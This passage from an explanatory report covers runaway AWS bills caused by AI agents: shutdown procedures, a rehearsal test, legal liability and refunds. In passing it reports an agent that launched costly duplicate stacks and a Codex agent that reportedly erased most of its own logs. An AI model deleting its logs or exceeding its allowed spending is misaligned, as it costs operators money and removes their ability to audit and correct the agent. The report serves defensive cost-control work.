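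The comparison works only if the operator can tell which job is spending the money. HKU SPACE's *Introducing granular cost attribution for Amazon Bedrock* explains that AWS's detailed billing export can show the user or role behind Bedrock charges, so giving each job its own role separates the costs. If all calls pass through a gateway, the export shows only the gateway's role, so the gateway has to record which agent made each call.

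### How to shut everything down

Stopping the agent does not stop the machines, which in the DN42 case may have been costing about $271 an hour. The operator should therefore prepare a shutdown procedure that covers the whole account:

1. **Block new launches and model calls.** The operator applies an SCP that still allows requests to view, stop and delete resources. Without this block, the agent can replace machines as fast as the operator removes them.
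2. **Stop the agent and its helpers.** An AWS policy has no effect on a model supplier outside AWS, so a looping agent can keep adding charges there. The operator should end every session, cancel any scheduled restart and revoke the agent's keys.
3. **Halt automatic scaling.** AWS's scaling service launches machines through a role that SCPs don't restrict, so it can replace machines even after the block.
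4. **Delete the stacks, then any remaining machines, in every region.** Deleting a stack normally removes its load balancers and databases too, which would keep charging if the operator deleted only the machines.
5. **Look for anything that still charges.** Disks, fixed addresses and long-term purchases can outlast the machines.
6. **Keep the logs.** The operator will need them to find the cause and to ask for a refund.

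Services other than automatic scaling also bring machines back. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* warns that Elastic Beanstalk, a service for running web applications, relaunches whatever a customer stops. OpsWorks, another management service, can treat a deleted machine as a failure and restart it. AWS therefore recommends deleting resources through the service that created them, and removing a load balancer before the machines behind it.

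Turning off an AWS region makes runaway charges harder to stop, because AWS continues to charge for the resources there and the customer can no longer reach them. To stop the charges, the customer has to turn the region back on and delete the resources before turning it off again.

Deleted machines can also leave behind snapshots, which are saved copies of a disk. Deleting a snapshot may free less space than it takes up, because a later snapshot stores only what has changed and relies on the earlier one for the rest. In AWS's example, a first snapshot takes up 10 gigabytes and a second adds 4. Deleting the first frees only 4 gigabytes, because the second still needs the other 6.

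Some AWS charges continue after a customer closes the account. AWS bills for Reserved Instances until their term ends, and Marketplace subscriptions stay active until the customer cancels them.

The operator has to protect the logs before anything goes wrong. If the agent created the storage that holds them, deleting its stack could delete them too, and the agent in the reported Codex incident supposedly erased most of its own logs. Copying the logs to an account the agent can't reach avoids both problems. After the theft, METR stopped the compromised machine and took an image of it, which preserved the evidence. At AWS's example rate of 5 cents per gigabyte a month, a 100-gigabyte snapshot costs $5 a month.

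Because of the billing delay, the recorded bill will keep rising for a day or two after a successful shutdown. To check that the shutdown worked, the operator should look at when the use took place, not when the charge appeared. A charge for use in the hour before the shutdown is expected, but a charge for use the following afternoon means that something is still running.

### A rehearsal for a few dollars

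An operator can test the procedure cheaply in a spare account with the same permissions and alerts as the agent's. Suppose the account has two open regions and a quota of 5 vCPUs in each. In each region, the agent creates a stack with four of the smallest m8g machines, and automatic scaling keeps a fifth running. Together, the ten machines cost about 45 cents an hour. The operator also leaves an unused disk and a fixed IP address in one region, and has two helper agents make cheap model calls.

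Then a colleague who didn't write the procedure should carry it out without knowing when the test will start. The time limits below are reasonable starting points, but an account that can spend quickly needs shorter ones.

| Part of the test | What counts as passing |
|---|---|
| Warning | Somebody reads the alert within 15 minutes of the first launch |
| Block | Five minutes later, new launches fail in both regions |
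| Agents | The agent and its helpers make no more calls |
| Machines | None are running an hour after the alert, and none return in the next hour |
| Leftovers | The colleague finds and removes the disk and the address |
| Logs | Somebody else can work out from them what each agent launched and when |
| Other work | The company's website and other agents keep running |
| Bill | Two days later, the only charges for use after the shutdown are for copies kept on purpose |

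If any part fails, the operator should fix it and repeat the whole test, because a change to one step can break another.

The operator also learns from the rehearsal how long a shutdown takes, which is the hardest number to guess when estimating exposure. Suppose it takes 50 minutes from the first launch. In an account that can spend $10.80 an hour, a runaway agent would cost $9 in that time. If the account also allowed the DN42 machines' maximum egress, at $2,280 an hour, the loss would be $1,900, and the operator would want an automatic block.

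The operator should test any budget action separately, because it runs only after billing data arrives. With a $1 budget, the ten machines pass the threshold in a little over two hours. If AWS takes another 24 hours to act, the machines cost $11 more, for a total of about $12.

### Who owes the money

The operator almost certainly owes the bill. AWS's customer agreement (2026), updated in June, makes customers responsible for "all activities that occur under your account", whether or not they authorised them. The only exception is activity caused by AWS's breach of the agreement, and carrying out a permitted request is very unlikely to count as one.

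Another clause treats anything the customer permits a "person or entity" to do as the customer's own action. AWS kept this clause when it revised the agreement in August, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. It is unclear whether a program counts as a person or entity, but the clause on account activity is broad enough that AWS doesn't need this one.

The agreement also limits the damages each side can owe the other, but the limit doesn't apply to charges for using AWS. Customers can't withhold the part of a bill they dispute, and AWS may charge 1.5% interest a month on late payments, or about $98 a month on the DN42 bill. AWS can suspend an account for non-payment and still bill for charges during the suspension.

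AWS normally bills monthly, but it may bill sooner if it suspects fraud or doubts that a customer will pay. This may explain why the DN42 operator's card showed several charges within about a day.

American law also gives the operator little help. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. A federal law on electronic signatures and the rules on commercial sales also apply to electronic transactions. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action" without a person's review. This definition fits AI agents well, though it also covers much simpler programs.

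Minnesota's version of the rule on automated contracts (Minnesota Statutes, *325L.14 AUTOMATED TRANSACTIONS*) allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. The rule appears to cover an AI agent's launch request to AWS's automated interface. The operator has usually already accepted the customer agreement, so AWS may not need to show that each launch formed a new contract. The rule mainly makes it harder for an operator to avoid paying by arguing that no person approved the launch.

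An operator might argue instead that the agent went beyond its instructions, as companies sometimes do when an employee makes an unauthorised deal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, which discusses agents that shop for consumers, describes a growing debate about whether the law on unauthorised deals applies to AI agents. The argument would be weak in the DN42 case because the operator had given the agent full access and AWS couldn't see the agent's instructions.

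UETA's rule on errors is more promising for an individual. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that individuals may cancel an automated transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and that a seller can't remove this right by contract. A person whose agent launched the wrong machines could point out that AWS's interface showed no price and asked for no confirmation. AWS could answer that the agent could have terminated the machines a minute later, when they had cost only a few cents. It's unclear how a court would rule, and a company may not be able to use a rule that protects individuals.

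Customers of AWS's American company must take disputes to arbitration, or to small claims court if the claim qualifies, and can't bring a group claim. For most surprise bills, asking AWS for a refund is quicker and more likely to work.

### When providers give refunds

AWS often reduces surprise bills, but at its own discretion. Willison (2024), in *30th April 2024*, writes that AWS refunded Pocwierz's bill for the empty storage bucket "as an exception". In *Good news! AWS === FML refund!*, a developer describes a $20 billing alarm that went off only when the bill had reached $1,102. After a long exchange, AWS refunded 83%, which left about $187 to pay.

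These reports can't show how often AWS grants refunds, because people who get their money back may be more likely to write about it. Waiting for an answer is also risky. In one unconfirmed report, *Unexpected Billing, case unassigned after 4 days, need assistance with $2K refund*, a startup says AWS suspended its account over an unpaid bill of $1,717.65 after its free credit ran out, locking it out of its production data. Four days after asking for help, the startup was still waiting for AWS to assign someone to the case.

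The DN42 operator says AWS cut the bill from $6,531.30 to $1,894, while OpenAI refunded none of the just under $500 it billed Albergotti, the Semafor editor. Albergotti had Codex write the complaint, passed its messages to OpenAI's support chatbot, and reached a person only by contacting the press department.

Albergotti seemed to have the better claim, because OpenAI had supplied both the agent that looped and the model calls it wasted, whereas AWS had only rented out the machines that the DN42 agent ordered. The DN42 operator may have succeeded because duplicate stacks are easy to recognise as a mistake, or because a person at AWS looked at the case. Neither company has explained its decision, and two cases are too few to show that AWS is generally more generous. An operator estimating exposure should therefore assume no refund.

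To support a refund claim, the University of Illinois' *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cost Control Best Practices* asks its staff and students for the account number, the start and end dates, the services involved, who used them and how, and the reason for the refund. If an agent ran up the charges, the operator should also include the log entries that show the repeated launches, the time of the shutdown and the limits now in place. If the agent bought another company's software through AWS Marketplace, AWS sends the customer to the seller for a refund.
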